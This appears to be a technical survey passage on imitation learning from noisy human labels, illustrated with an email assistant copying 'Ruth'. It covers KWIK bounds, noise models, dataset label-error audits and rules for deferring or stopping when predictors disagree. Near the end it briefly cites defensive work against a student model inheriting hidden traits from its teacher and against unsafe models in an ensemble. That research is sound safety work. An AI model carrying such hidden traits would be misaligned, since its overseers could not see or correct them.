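Suppose Ruth accepts about seven in ten lunch invitations from old colleagues, and nothing in the messages explains which ones she accepts. Enumeration and the halving algorithm can't describe this habit, because they consider only rules that give one fixed answer to each message, and they discard a rule after a single contradiction. The assistant needs hypotheses that assign probabilities to her answers. It also needs a definition of what counts as copying her, since she doesn't always answer identical messages the same way.

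### Copying the usual answer or the whole pattern

If the assistant accepts every such lunch, which is Ruth's most likely answer, its reply matches hers 70 per cent of the time. If it instead accepts 70 per cent of them at random, as she does, the replies match 0.7² + 0.3², or 58 per cent, of the time. A learner that wants few wrong replies should therefore copy the most likely answer, known as the *mode*. Selective sampling, in the version of Sekhari and colleagues, has this aim, and so does label-efficient prediction when each wrong reply has a loss of 1. If the loss is the squared error of a predicted probability, the learner should predict the true frequencies.

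Copying Ruth's most common response also leaves out her slips. If she misreads one date in fifty, a learner that matches her frequencies will too.

But a learner that always gives the most likely answer can produce a pattern that Ruth would almost never produce. If she decides on each of 20 lunches independently, the chance that she accepts them all is 0.7²⁰, or about 1 in 1,250, while the learner is certain to accept them all.

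In Cohen and colleagues' travel agency example, an assistant that always made the employee's most likely choice would lose clients. Suppose a client wants a restaurant with many vegetarian dishes two times in three, and the assistant recommends one every time. Each recommendation is 1.5 times as likely if the client always wants such a restaurant as it is under his actual probabilities, and 1.5¹² is about 130. A client quits once some other set of probabilities makes his recommendations more than 100 times as likely as his own probabilities do, so he would leave by the twelfth. The Bayesian imitator tries to match the employee's frequencies because its purpose is to make events unfold as they would have under her.

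A KWIK learner can serve either aim if it learns probabilities. If it estimates that the person gives an answer with probability 0.7, accurate to within 0.05, the assistant can tell that this answer is the more likely one and about how often to give it.

### Learning one probability

The simplest case is a single kind of message, to which Ruth says "yes" with an unknown probability *p*. The coin-learning algorithm of Li and colleagues abstains on the first *T* messages of this kind and afterwards predicts the share of "yes" among her answers, p̂. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far the average of independent answers strays from the truth:

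Pr(|p̂ − *p*| ≥ ε) ≤ 2e^(−2*T*ε²).

The learner may fail with probability at most δ. Setting the right-hand side to δ and solving for *T* gives

*T* = ln(2/δ) / (2ε²).

With ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, this is 5.3 divided by 0.005, or about 1,060 questions. If Ruth could state *p*, one question would be enough. Halving ε quadruples the number, while dividing δ by ten adds only about 460.

Unlike SAGE, this algorithm stops asking about a kind of message even if Ruth accepts it only half the time, because its guarantee covers its estimate of her probability of accepting, not its prediction of her next answer. It asks just as often about a kind of message that she always accepts.

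Since δ is the failure probability for the whole run, an assistant with 200 kinds of message has to learn each kind with a failure probability of δ/200. It then needs about 2,120 answers per kind, or 424,000 in all, which is 23 years of mail at fifty messages a day.

In the travel agency, each of the employee's answers settles four requirements and so provides evidence about several probabilities at once. Learning all twelve probabilities therefore takes about 4,670 questions at the same ε and δ. The Bayesian imitator asked about 487 questions in the simulation, because it only had to tell 1/3, 2/3 and 1 apart.

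### Linear rules with noisy answers

To avoid learning each kind of message separately, the assistant could assume that Ruth's chance of accepting is a weighted sum of *d* features. If she reported that chance exactly, *d* questions would be enough, as in the route-finding example. With noisy answers, the KWIK bound rises to the order of *d*³/ε⁴ questions, which is 80 million for 20 features and ε = 0.1.

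*Exploring compact reinforcement-learning representations with linear regression* (Walsh, Szita and colleagues, 2009) gives a simpler learner with a smaller bound on the number of questions. The learner fits the weights by least squares, after adding one made-up observation per feature with the answer zero. Without these observations, the first few answers would fit many different weights equally well. The learner also keeps a *d* × *d* matrix *Q*, which starts as the identity matrix. Each answer shrinks *Q* in the direction of the message asked about. Given a new message *x*, scaled to length at most 1, the learner predicts if the length of *Qx* is below a threshold α and asks otherwise.

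The threshold controls both sources of error. The made-up observations distort the prediction by at most α times the length of the true weight vector. The noise in past answers contributes a weighted sum whose squared weights add up to at most α, so its typical size is √α. An accuracy of ε therefore requires an α of about ε², up to logarithmic factors.

Walsh and colleagues bound the number of questions by tracking the sum of the diagonal entries of *Q*. The sum starts at *d*, stays positive, and falls by at least α²/2 with each question, so the learner can ask at most 2*d*/α² questions, which is of order *d*/ε⁴. In the example this is about 200,000, ignoring constants and logarithms.

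However, the proof relies on more labels than a KWIK learner receives. It sums the chance of error over all the messages the learner answers, and the total stays finite because those messages also shrink *Q*, which happens only if the learner sees their labels. If labels arrive only with questions, the learner must use one set of Ruth's answers for every later message. A standard bound that covers all those messages at once makes α smaller by a further factor of about *d*, and 2*d*/α² is then of order *d*³/ε⁴ again. The improvement would therefore help an assistant whose replies Ruth always reads. For an assistant that hears from her only when it asks, the least-squares learner from selective sampling has the better bound, about *d*/ε².

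### Choosing among several noisy predictors

The assistant may have several predictors and not know which to trust. *The Adaptive k-Meteorologists Problem and Its Application to Structure Learning* (Diuk, Li and Leffler, 2009) compares this to moving to a town with *k* weather forecasters. Each morning every forecaster gives a chance of rain, and each evening you see only whether it rained. One forecaster always gives the true chance.

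Estimating that chance by counting would require the same weather conditions to recur many times. Squared errors can combine evidence from different days. If the true chance is *p* and a forecaster gives *q*, the expected squared error is

(*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*).

The second term is the same for every forecaster, so the one who gives the true chance has the smallest error on average.

Their learner works as follows:

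1. If all the remaining predictions lie within ε of each other, it answers with the midpoint between the highest and the lowest.
2. Otherwise it abstains and sees the outcome. For every pair of predictors at least ε/2 apart, it adds the difference between their squared errors to a running total for that pair.
3. Once a pair has had *m* such comparisons, it discards the predictor with the larger total error.

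When the learner abstains, the highest and lowest predictions are more than ε apart, so the true predictor is at least ε/2 away from one of them. Each abstention thus adds a comparison to at least one pair that includes the true predictor. There are *k* − 1 such pairs and each is compared at most *m* times, so the learner abstains at most (*k* − 1)*m* times. A calculation like Hoeffding's shows that *m* = (8/ε²) ln(*k*/δ) comparisons for each pair are enough to keep the true predictor with probability at least 1 − δ.

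For ten predictors of Ruth's answers, with ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, the limit is about 199,000 questions. With exact labels, enumeration would need at most nine questions for ten rules. Diuk and colleagues also prove that no KWIK learner can improve on a limit of order (*k*/ε²) ln(*k*/δ). An adversary can make the learner eliminate the wrong predictors one at a time, and each elimination is as hard as finding the better of two slot machines with slightly different odds.

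The predictors may themselves be KWIK learners, for example one for each set of features that might matter to Ruth. Diuk and colleagues tested this on a simulated stock-trading task where a program had to discover which variables influence which. Over ten runs, it earned about as much as a program given this information at the start, within the margin of error. It used seven samples per predictor, the smallest number that worked in a search over settings.

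### Can any KWIK learner be made to tolerate noise?

Li and colleagues left open whether there is a general way to convert a KWIK algorithm for exact labels into one for noisy labels. The conversion would be easy if the learner could ask about the same message many times and get independent answers, because their average would approach the exact label. But the environment chooses the messages, and the learner gets one answer per abstention. Even if the assistant could ask Ruth twice about the same lunch, she would probably repeat herself, so her answers wouldn't be independent. In 2008, Li and colleagues had no bound even for the noisy version of the problem of the hidden point in the plane, which takes three questions when the distances are exact.

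The method of Diuk and colleagues works for any finite list of candidates, but its bound on the number of questions is proportional to the length of the list. The class of 2²⁰ parity rules takes 20 questions to learn with exact labels, whereas the bound allows more than a million.

For yes-or-no rules, the SAGE bound gives a better conversion. Suppose Ruth follows one fixed rule but sends the opposite reply with a constant probability, which the assistant knows, so that her margin is always γ. The scores of any two rules on a message are then either equal or 2γ apart. At scales below 2γ, the eluder dimension is therefore the same as for exact labels, where it equals the number of questions *B* that an adversary can force. Up to constants and logarithms, the number of questions with noise is at most

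*B* · ln |*H*| / γ².

By Hanneke's inequality, log₂ |*H*| is at most *B*, so a class that takes *B* questions to learn with exact labels takes at most about *B*²/γ² with noisy ones. If Ruth follows a parity rule nine times in ten, γ is 0.8 and the first formula gives about 430 questions. The bound covers every yes-or-no class that a KWIK learner can handle with exact labels, because no infinite class has a finite *B*.

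For yes-or-no rules with this kind of noise, computing time may be an obstacle to a general scheme, but the number of questions is not. Nobody knows a fast algorithm for learning parity rules from noisy labels, and some cryptography relies on the problem being hard. For rules with numerical answers, the coin and regression algorithms each handle only their own class of rules.

Li and colleagues also asked what to do when the truth is outside the hypothesis class. The proof of Diuk and colleagues allows for a small misfit, because it requires only that one predictor stay within ε/8 of Ruth's true probability. If the best predictor is off by at most 0.01, a designer can set ε as low as 0.08. With a larger misfit, an adversary could send only messages on which a poor predictor is closer to the truth, and the learner would discard the best one. The agnostic KWIK model of Szita and Szepesvári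 allows for misfits, but learning is slower.

### Small errors over a long run

These KWIK guarantees fix ε in advance, and a fixed error can add up, as it did for the assistant whose replies each had a 1 per cent chance of losing the client. Suppose a client of the travel agency quits the first time it recommends a restaurant without a Michelin star. An imitator that asks for the star with probability 0.95 each time has a 64 per cent chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of losing him within 20 recommendations.

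The simplest general bound adds the errors at each step. Twenty steps with an error of 0.05 give a total of 1, which allows what happens under the learner to differ completely from what happens under the demonstrator. A tighter argument limits the difference to 64 per cent after 20 steps, but that limit rises to 99 per cent after 90 steps. The problem gets worse with more possible actions. If there are ten and each probability is off by 0.05, the error per step can be as large as 0.25, and the simple bound reaches 1 after four steps.

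A smaller ε only delays the problem, because no fixed ε is small enough for a run of unlimited length. Keeping the sum of the errors at 0.1 over 20 steps requires an ε of 0.005, and the coin formula then gives about 106,000 answers for each kind of message. That number grows with 1/ε², so a run ten times as long requires a hundred times as many answers.

An additive error bound also allows a learner to give some probability to an action that the demonstrator never takes. Suppose two predictors remain for whether Ruth would forward a confidential file at a client's request. Predictor A gives a probability of 0, and predictor B gives 0.04. With ε = 0.05, the learner of Diuk and colleagues treats them as consistent, stops asking about such requests and uses the midpoint, 0.02. If A is right and the assistant samples its actions from this estimate, it forwards about one requested file in fifty,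 although Ruth would never forward any. This may continue indefinitely, because the learner can eliminate one of the predictors only if they disagree more strongly about other messages.

The coin algorithm would do better here, because the average of 1,060 refusals is zero. But someone who forwards one such file in 350 would also have a 5 per cent chance of refusing 1,060 times in a row.

Under its minimum rule, the Bayesian imitator forwards the file with probability 0, refuses with probability 0.96 and asks Ruth with the remaining 0.04. If A is right, the assistant never forwards a file, and each refusal from Ruth reduces B's weight relative to A's by 4 per cent. Starting from equal weights, about 226 answers bring B's weight below one part in 10,000. At one question per 25 requests, that takes about 5,600 requests. If α is one in 10,000, B then leaves the top set and the questions stop.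 If B is right, A is eliminated the first time Ruth forwards a file, which takes 25 answers on average. Until then, files go out less often than they should.

Under the minimum rule, the disagreement that makes the assistant hold back also makes it ask the questions that resolve the disagreement. An averaging learner can stop asking while the disagreement remains. The minimum rule's advantage depends on the true policy being in the class and staying in the top set. If the person would never forward a certain kind of file, but the best available policy gives forwarding it a probability of 0.001, the assistant may forward one in a thousand. The KWIK definition allows an error that small because it only requires accuracy to within ε.

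Cohen and colleagues also measure the accumulated difference by *relative entropy*, the average logarithm of how much more likely a history is under the imitator than under the demonstrator. It becomes infinite as soon as the imitator may do something the demonstrator never does, so it can be infinite for the midpoint learner from the first step. As long as the true policy stays in the top set, their bound for the minimum rule grows like *t*^(2/3), where *t* is the number of steps. The average per step therefore goes to zero, whereas a constant error at each step can make the total grow in proportion to *t*.

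The total can still grow without limit, and for some demonstrators it does so for every learner. If Ruth's chance of accepting could be any number between 0 and 1, an estimate of it from *n* answers is off by about 1/√*n*. Even an assistant that saw her answer to every message would accumulate a relative entropy of about ½ ln *n* after *n* messages, or about 7 after a million. With a short list of candidate probabilities, as in the travel agency, the total can stay bounded, because the weight of each wrong candidate falls exponentially with the number of answers that test it.

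## Human error and the noise the theorems assume

Ruth's undecided lunches are part of how she behaves, but some of her answers are errors she would take back if someone pointed them out, as when she misreads a date or mistakes a client's message for an advertisement. Most guarantees for a learner that asks questions depend on a *noise model*, an assumption about how her answers may differ from the rule the learner is trying to find.

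### Five noise models

Suppose her rule is to accept any invitation with at least five days' notice.

- With no noise, all her answers follow the rule. KWIK enumeration and the halving algorithm need this.
- Her answers may be fresh draws from a distribution that depends only on the input. For example, she accepts at six days' notice with probability 0.9, and what she said last time has no effect on what she says next.
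- *Massart noise* puts a limit on these draws. On every input, her answer contradicts the rule with probability at most η, for some η below one half. With η = 0.4, she may wrongly decline 40 per cent of invitations at five days' notice and none at eight. Her margin is then at least 1 − 2η = 0.2 everywhere, as in the worked example for SAGE.
- *Tsybakov noise* allows inputs on which she is exactly undecided, but they must be rare. For some constants *c* and ρ, and every ε between 0 and 1, at most a share *c*ε^ρ of inputs has a margin of ε or less. With *c* = 1 and ρ = 2, that is 1 per cent of messages at ε = 0.1 and 4 per cent at ε = 0.2.
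- The *l-bias* model of Zhang and Chaudhuri involves no randomness. Her answers follow some rule in the class on all but at most *l* inputs, and an adversary may choose these exceptions. With *l* = 2, she might decline two particular invitations that gave a week's notice, and she would decline them again if the same messages came back.

Tsybakov's condition covers the ground between a fixed margin and no margin at all. SAGE's regret bound was about ε*T*_ε + *R*/ε, with *R* the excess error of the regression method. If *T* messages come from one fixed distribution and *c* is 1, then *T*_ε, the number with a margin of at most ε, is at most about ε^ρ · *T*, and the two terms are equal when ε^(ρ+2) = *R*/*T*. So the regret is on the order of

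*R*^((ρ+1)/(ρ+2)) · *T*^(1/(ρ+2)).

The same calculation for the number of questions gives

(*R*θ)^(ρ/(ρ+2)) · *T*^(2/(ρ+2)),

where θ is the disagreement coefficient. Sekhari and colleagues show that the fixed-distribution variant of SAGE achieves both rates without knowing ρ. The table takes a million messages, *R* = 7 and θ = 10, and ignores constants and logarithms.

| ρ | Messages with a margin of 0.1 or less | Regret | Questions |
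|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | any number | 2,600 | 1,000,000 |
| 1 | at most 10 per cent | 370 | 41,000 |
| 2 | at most 1 per cent | 140 | 8,400 |

As ρ grows, the powers of *T* shrink toward zero and the bounds approach those for a fixed margin.

### Why *l* exceptions can force *l* errors

The l-bias model is the only one of the five that allows Ruth to make the same error every time, and its guarantees are weaker as a result. Suppose the class contains a single rule, "always accept", so the assistant has only the exceptions to learn, and suppose it may make *k* errors, with *k* less than *l*. An adversary sends a new message every round and chooses Ruth's answer to it. If the assistant accepts, Ruth declines, which uses up one exception. If the assistant declines or abstains, Ruth accepts. Every answer the assistant gives is then an error, so it can answer at most *k* times and must abstain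 on every other message, however many there are. Ruth's answers still fit the model because they include at most *k* exceptions, fewer than the *l* it allows.

A learner must therefore be allowed at least *l* errors if it is to stop abstaining eventually. For some infinite classes it must be allowed at least *l* + *d*, where *d* is the Littlestone dimension. Zhang and Chaudhuri's example corresponds to Ruth wanting up to *d* events from an unlimited supply of reference codes. Without noise, *d* errors are enough. With *l* exceptions, the assistant can't tell a wanted event from an exception, so the problem is the same as if she wanted up to *l* + *d* events. Randomizing its answers doesn't help, because both limits also hold for the expected number of errors.

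Once the learner is allowed at least *l* errors, a finite class *H* is manageable again. Errors and abstentions together number at most

e(*k* + 1) · |*H*|^(1/(*k*+1−*l*)).

With 1,000 rules and five exceptions, this is about 16,000 if the assistant is allowed five errors and about 217 if it is allowed seven.

The model counts errors against the answers Ruth gave. If an exception to her rule is a slip, an assistant that follows the rule does what she would have wanted, but the model still counts an error. If she meant to treat that client differently, the assistant is wrong. Her answers alone don't show which it is.

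The number of slips, *l*, also grows with the length of the run. If Ruth slips on one message in a hundred, *l* is 10,000 for a million messages, and an assistant allowed 10,010 errors makes at most about 51,000 errors and abstentions in total. If she slips on one in ten, the corresponding limit is about 509,000, or half the messages.

### How often people's labels are wrong

An error rate of one in ten is realistic for some kinds of labelling. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (Larson and Leach, 2026) audits a collection of 400,000 scanned documents from lawsuits against tobacco companies, which researchers use to test document classifiers. Seven student volunteers spent about two years comparing every label with written criteria for 16 categories, and the project lead reviewed every label they rejected or doubted. About 10.5 per cent of the labels were wrong, with error rates ranging from 1.5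 per cent for résumés to 31 per cent for letters.

The errors mostly run in one direction. Of the pages labelled "letter" that the team could assign to another category, 84 per cent were memos. Independent random errors around a correct rule would not produce this pattern unless the two categories were hard to tell apart, and near the boundary between them the wrong label may well be the more common one, which the Massart noise condition rules out. The clearest case is a placeholder page that reads "image not available online". It belongs to no category, but 375 of the 494 pages with this phrase are labelled "advertisement". All 45 classifiers that Larson and Leach trained on the original labels classified every such page in the test set as an advertisement, including those with other labels.

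Selective sampling does not protect against errors like these. If Ruth regularly mistakes one client's invitations for advertisements, the assistant will learn to decline them, estimate a large margin and stop asking her about them. Larson and Leach reject automatic error detection because a model trained on a systematic error is confident in it.

The error rate also depends on who checks the labels. Two teams have relabelled the 50,000 validation images in ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, found that 11.1 per cent of the original labels were wrong according to one relabelling and 15.7 per cent according to the other. The two agree on whether the original label is right for only 86 per cent of images. On CIFAR-10, an easier collection, a 2019 study gathered about 50 human votes per image, and the majority vote contradicts the official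 label for only 0.8 per cent of images.

Some of this disagreement is not error. The more recent relabelling, reported in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, 2026), found that 33.3 per cent of the images show objects from several classes and 3.8 per cent show none. Two people who name different objects in the same photograph can both be right, but all five noise models assume that each input has one best answer, so at least one of them would count as mistaken.

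Guo also looked at the images that were hardest for machines. Sixty-six classifiers all failed on 1,892 of them, and among those with a clear relabelling, 61 per cent had a wrong original label. Only 11 per cent were correctly labelled pictures of a single object in which no classifier had named anything present. Wrong labels would be somewhat concentrated among the hardest images even if they were spread evenly across the dataset, because a good classifier's correct answer is marked wrong when the label is wrong. Similarly, a designer who collects the replies that a well-trained assistant failed to predict, and trains it harder on those, may mostly be teaching it Ruth's mistakes.

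### Asking the same person again

Learners that average repeated answers need those answers to be independent, but a person doing careful work on familiar material gives nearly identical answers each time. In *Correction as Annotation* (2026), one expert marked the grammar of medieval Latin documents in rounds weeks or months apart, with no record of earlier decisions. On passages that recurred almost word for word, the expert's choices matched 99.3 to 100 per cent of the time. The paper calls these figures an upper bound because consistency is easiest on repeated passages.

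Judgements of taste are fairly stable too. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), people rated pairs of responses on a five-point scale, then rated some pairs again much later in reverse order. Their ratings moved by only 0.21 to 0.33 points on average. Different people agreed less well, with rank correlations of 0.69 for form and about 0.45 for meaning, where 1 is perfect agreement. So each rater seems to have had a personal standard, and asking the same rater again would mostly have produced similar ratings.

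Suppose Ruth misreads one message in ten. If her errors were independent each time she was asked about a message, taking the majority of three answers would reduce the error rate to 2.8 per cent, and the majority of five would reduce it to 0.9 per cent. If she misreads the same messages each time, the rate stays at 10 per cent.

People do change their answers when the task calls for interpretation. In *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not*, Shvets (2026) had one expert divide three Sumerian myths into segments and give each segment one of seven functions, then repeat the task months later. The expert cut the texts in much the same places but labeled the segments differently in every myth. The changes were systematic, since both readings went through much the same functions but started one step apart. This breaks a different assumption, because SAGE looks for one fixed function that gives Ruth's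 probabilities, and her answers in March and September may come from two different ones.

There is less direct evidence about fatigue. *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026) used kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement, to measure agreement among people labelling tweets. Kappa was 0.98 for tweets that all the annotators labelled within a minute of one another, and 33 points lower for tweets labelled more than a day apart. The long gaps came mostly in later batches, when the annotators were under academic pressure, so the study can't separate tiredness from the passage of time or from differences between batches. *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (2026) has a cleaner design, in which annotators label the same texts before and after a long annotation job. Ruth could do the same with fifty old invitations, but this would miss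 any errors she makes both times.

### Asking several people

Several labellers help if their errors are independent. Suppose three colleagues each misjudge about 10 per cent of Ruth's messages, and half of those messages mislead all three. If their other errors are independent, a majority vote is wrong about 6 per cent of the time. Adding more colleagues who are misled by the same messages cannot bring that below 5 per cent.

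People may also use different thresholds for the same judgement. In *Automatic Evaluation of Mental Health Stigma in Online Communication* (2026), annotators decided whether online messages expressed stigma. A newcomer flagged 66.7 per cent of the items, while two experienced annotators flagged 30.0 and 24.7 per cent, and exact agreement fell from 62 per cent in the previous round to 39 per cent. The result of a vote between such people depends on who votes. It is also the wrong target for an imitator of one person, because Ruth's partner may reasonably accept invitations that she would decline.

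If the aim is to combine several people's skills, Sekhari and colleagues offer a guarantee. They give the example of chess players, some strong in openings and others in endgames. Each of *M* experts has a separate probability for each answer, and every question goes to all of them. The designer supplies an aggregation rule that turns their probabilities into one target answer. Suppose Ruth, her partner and her bookkeeper would accept a message with probabilities 0.45, 0.95 and 0.45:

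- If each person's more likely answer counts as one vote, the target is to decline, by two votes to one.
- If the rule picks one of the three at random, the overall chance of accepting is about 62 per cent, so the target is to accept.
- If only people with a margin above 0.2 may vote, only the partner counts, and the target is again to accept.

The learner runs a regression for each expert and queries them when uncertainty about their probabilities could change the combined answer. The regression term in the regret bound is a sum over the experts, so three experts roughly triple it. The bound depends on the number of messages where small errors in the estimated probabilities would flip the target, rather than on Ruth's margin. For a single reply, the bound grows with 1/ε² instead of SAGE's 1/ε, although smooth rules such as the random pick allow a better rate.

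The aggregation rule has to be right from the start, since the learner never finds out which expert was correct. The third rule has the advantage of ignoring people who are guessing, but a margin measures only how consistently someone answers. A clerk who files every memo as a letter has the largest possible margin, so the rule would trust that clerk's labels on memos even though they are always wrong.

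### Errors that no guarantee covers

Zhu's method of abstaining deals only with inputs on which people are undecided. It still assumes that labels are drawn at random according to fixed probabilities, so the learner treats a consistent error as a clear answer.

Label-efficient prediction needs no noise model, and the Bayesian imitator's guarantee can hold for Ruth with her habitual errors included, if some policy in its class makes the same errors. In both cases, the guarantee includes reproducing those errors. That is acceptable if the aim is to handle her mail as it would have been handled without the assistant. Guaranteeing that the replies match what she would say after a second look requires evidence of what she says then. She could, for instance, reconsider a random sample of settled messages with more time and without seeing her first answers. Even then, a misunderstanding that she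 never notices would appear in both answers.

A change in Ruth is hard to fit into any of the five models. If she takes on a new partner in June and starts accepting trips she used to decline, each of those answers contradicts the old rule. Under the l-bias model, exceptions accumulate for as long as the assistant runs, unless the class already includes rules that change with the date. Under SAGE's model, the assistant could have been sure about trips since May. If so, it won't ask her or learn that her answer has changed.

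## How much one question covers: a token, an action or a whole episode

The theorems count rounds, and for Ruth's assistant a round has so far been one invitation. Suppose the assistant now writes her replies as well. A language model writes text one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. The designer could let the assistant ask about each token, each reply or each thread of messages, and the guarantees mean something different in each case.

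Asking about individual tokens interrupts the person often. If the assistant defers with probability 0.01 at each token, it finishes only 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13 per cent, of 200-token replies without asking. On average, Ruth has to supply two tokens per reply, each in the middle of a sentence she didn't start. To leave 95 per cent of replies uninterrupted, the assistant would have to defer on at most one token in 3,900.

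### The minimum rule on two bits

The Bayesian imitator gives each action the lowest probability that any policy in its top set assigns to it, and defers with the remaining probability. Suppose a text is two bits long and the top set contains two policies. Policy A makes each bit a 1 with probability 0.5, and policy B with probability 0.6.

If a round is one bit, the assistant writes 1 with probability 0.5 and 0 with probability 0.4, so it proceeds with probability 0.9. It writes both bits unaided with probability 0.9², or 0.81. If a round is the whole text, it applies the same rule to the four possible texts:

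| Text | Under A | Under B | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.25 | 0.36 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| 01 | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| 00 | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.16 |

The last column adds up to 0.89, so the assistant now asks 11 per cent of the time instead of 19 per cent.

Larger rounds never reduce the chance of finishing unaided. Take any text *y* of *n* tokens, and let *m*ₜ be the lowest probability that any policy in the top set gives to token *t*, given the tokens before it. Every policy gives token *t* at least *m*ₜ, so every policy gives the whole text at least *m*₁ × … × *m*ₙ. This includes the policy that gives the text the least, and therefore

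min over policies of π(*y*) ≥ *m*₁ × *m*₂ × … × *m*ₙ.

Summed over all texts, the left side is the chance that the assistant finishes unaided when each question covers a whole text, and the right side is the chance when each question covers a single token. The top set is the same on both sides because the assistant's own tokens don't change its weights. The two sides differ on texts like 10, where A gives the lowest probability to the first bit and B to the second. The token rule multiplies these two lowest probabilities to get 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2, although every policy gives the text at least 0.24. If all the policies are deterministic, the two sides are equal.

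The assistant can apply the rule without going through every possible text. It draws a text from A, then sends it with probability equal to the lowest probability any policy gives that text, divided by the probability A gives it. Otherwise it asks Ruth.

### What a whole-text question costs

If a question covers a whole text, Ruth has to write all of it. The next table extends the example to longer texts and assumes that the weights of A and B stay fixed.

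| Length in bits | Finished unaided, bit by bit | Finished unaided, whole text | Bits Ruth writes, bit by bit | Bits Ruth writes, whole text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 81% | 89% | 0.2 | 0.22 |
| 20 | 12% | 66% | 2 | 6.9 |
| 200 | under one in a billion | 15% | 20 | 169 |

If a text is 200 bits long, asking about whole texts interrupts Ruth at most once per text, but she writes most of the text herself. However, each answer teaches the assistant more than an answer about a single bit. If A is her policy, and A and B start with equal weights, it takes about 451 of her bits on average to reduce B's weight to a ten-thousandth of A's. Getting those bits takes 451 questions about single bits, or about three questions about whole texts.

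Whole texts also give a stronger guarantee about unlikely events. An event's probability can rise by a factor of 1 + θ, where θ is the chance of deferring, and this factor applies once per text instead of once per bit. If A is Ruth's policy, a text of 200 ones becomes 1.1²⁰⁰, or about 190 million, times as likely when the assistant works bit by bit, though it is still extremely unlikely. With whole texts, it becomes only 1.85 times as likely.

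The imitator's bound on questions gets worse as a round covers more text, however, because the bound is proportional to the number of possible actions. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 50,000 possible actions if a round is one token, and about 10⁹⁴⁰ if a round is a text of 200 tokens.

The chance of finishing unaided still shrinks exponentially as texts get longer, but more slowly. In the example, it eventually falls by about 0.5 per cent per bit, compared with 10 per cent for the bit-by-bit rule. *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (2025) studies a related rule for combining several models, some of which may be unsafe. It notes that the overlap between ordinary language models may be exponentially small in the length of the output. Overlap is more natural for short or tightly specified answers, such as a chemical formula. The paper's algorithm makes up to *R* attempts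 before it abstains. With three models, if the two safe ones overlap by at least 0.2, it abstains with probability at most 0.9^*R*, or 12 per cent for 20 attempts. However, each extra attempt adds to the risk of a bad output.

When each question covers one token, models can disagree at points that are awkward for a person to continue from. *Defense via Consensus* (2026) applies the minimum rule token by token to two reference models, as a defence against a student model picking up hidden traits from its teacher. The rule abstains when no token appears in both models' lists of likely continuations. In tests with the model K2.6, it abstained inside or right after the name of an animal. A person asked to continue from the middle of a name would first have to work out what the word was meant to be.

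### SeqRejectron: stop the episode at the first disagreement

Another option is to make a single decision per episode, about when to stop. SeqRejectron, the stopping algorithm of Goel and colleagues, works this way. Suppose the old environment is Ruth's threads with domestic clients and the new one, for which the assistant has no replies of hers, is her threads with foreign clients. The assistant has to satisfy two conditions:

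- With domestic clients, it stops in at most a fraction ε of threads.
- With foreign clients, the expected cost it causes before stopping is at most ε more than Ruth's own over the same messages.

The algorithm has four steps:

1. Keep every policy that agrees with all of Ruth's actions in the old threads.
2. Choose any one of them to follow.
3. Use the situations from the new threads to choose a small set of the others as validators.
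4. Follow the chosen policy until any validator would act differently, then stop.

A simpler method would treat each of the *H* steps in a thread as a separate problem, with its own rule for when to stop. If each step has a chance γ of going wrong, the chances add up to about *H*γ over the thread, so γ has to be about ε/*H* to keep the sum near ε. The data needed for a tolerance of γ grows as 1/γ², so the total amount of data grows as *H*²/ε².

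SeqRejectron avoids this factor because, as in the proof for RAVIOLI, only the first reply that differs from Ruth's matters. The algorithm needs enough validators that one will probably object before the assistant sends that reply, and this number doesn't depend on the length of the thread. Ignoring constants, for a million policies, ε = 0.1 and threads of 20 messages, the step-by-step method needs about 550,000 threads and SeqRejectron needs about 1,400.

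The comparison assumes that costs are *sparse*, meaning that a thread's total cost stays below a constant however long the thread is, for instance if all that matters is whether the client leaves. If every message can be equally costly, the factor of *H*² returns. Each policy in the class must also use the same rule at every step. If Ruth might follow an unrelated rule for each message in a thread, the logarithm of the number of policies grows in proportion to *H*.

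The constants are large. For a million policies and 95 per cent confidence, the theorem's guarantee requires 140 validators and about 39,000 old threads to keep the stopping rate below 10 per cent, and another 130,000 new threads to keep the extra loss below 20 per cent of the maximum.

SeqRejectron stops without asking a question and doesn't learn from what happens next, so it would stop at the same point in later similar threads. The theorem doesn't account for the client's annoyance if the assistant abandons a negotiation halfway. It also doesn't limit how often the assistant stops with foreign clients, unless their threads resemble the old ones.

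If the best available policy differs from Ruth in a fraction Δ of threads, the stopping rate and the extra cost are on the order of √Δ, plus terms that shrink with more data. A policy that gets each message wrong with probability 0.005 differs from her at least once in about 10 per cent of 20-message threads, so √Δ is about 0.3.

#### When the demonstrator is random

If policies are random, stopping at the first difference is too strict. A and B differ on every bit, so the assistant would never write anything. Goel and colleagues therefore add up small differences and stop when the total for any validator exceeds a threshold θ. For two probability distributions *p* and *q* over actions, they measure the difference by the squared *Hellinger distance*,

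1 − Σ √(*p*(*a*) *q*(*a*)),

which is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they have no action in common. For one bit from A and B, it is about 0.005. With θ = 0.1, the assistant writes 19 bits and stops at the 20th. If a validator would never take an action that the assistant takes half the time, the distance is at least 0.29 and the assistant stops at once.

The sums Σ√(*pq*) multiply from step to step, so if the individual distances add up to at most θ, the squared distance between the two distributions over whole threads is also at most θ.

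Turning this into a limit on cost requires a much smaller threshold, because the difference in cost can be as large as the square root of twice the squared distance. For the theorem to guarantee that the extra cost stays below 10 per cent of the maximum, θ must be about 0.0008 if the other error allowance is the same size. With that θ, and with B as a validator for A, the assistant would stop at the first bit after all.

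The number of old threads that the proof requires grows as 1/ε⁵, compared with 1/ε² for fixed rules. Halving ε therefore takes 32 times as many threads instead of four times as many. Part of this growth may be due to a weakness of the proof, but Goel and colleagues show that growth of at least 1/ε³ is unavoidable for learners that follow a policy from the class, even with one step per episode.

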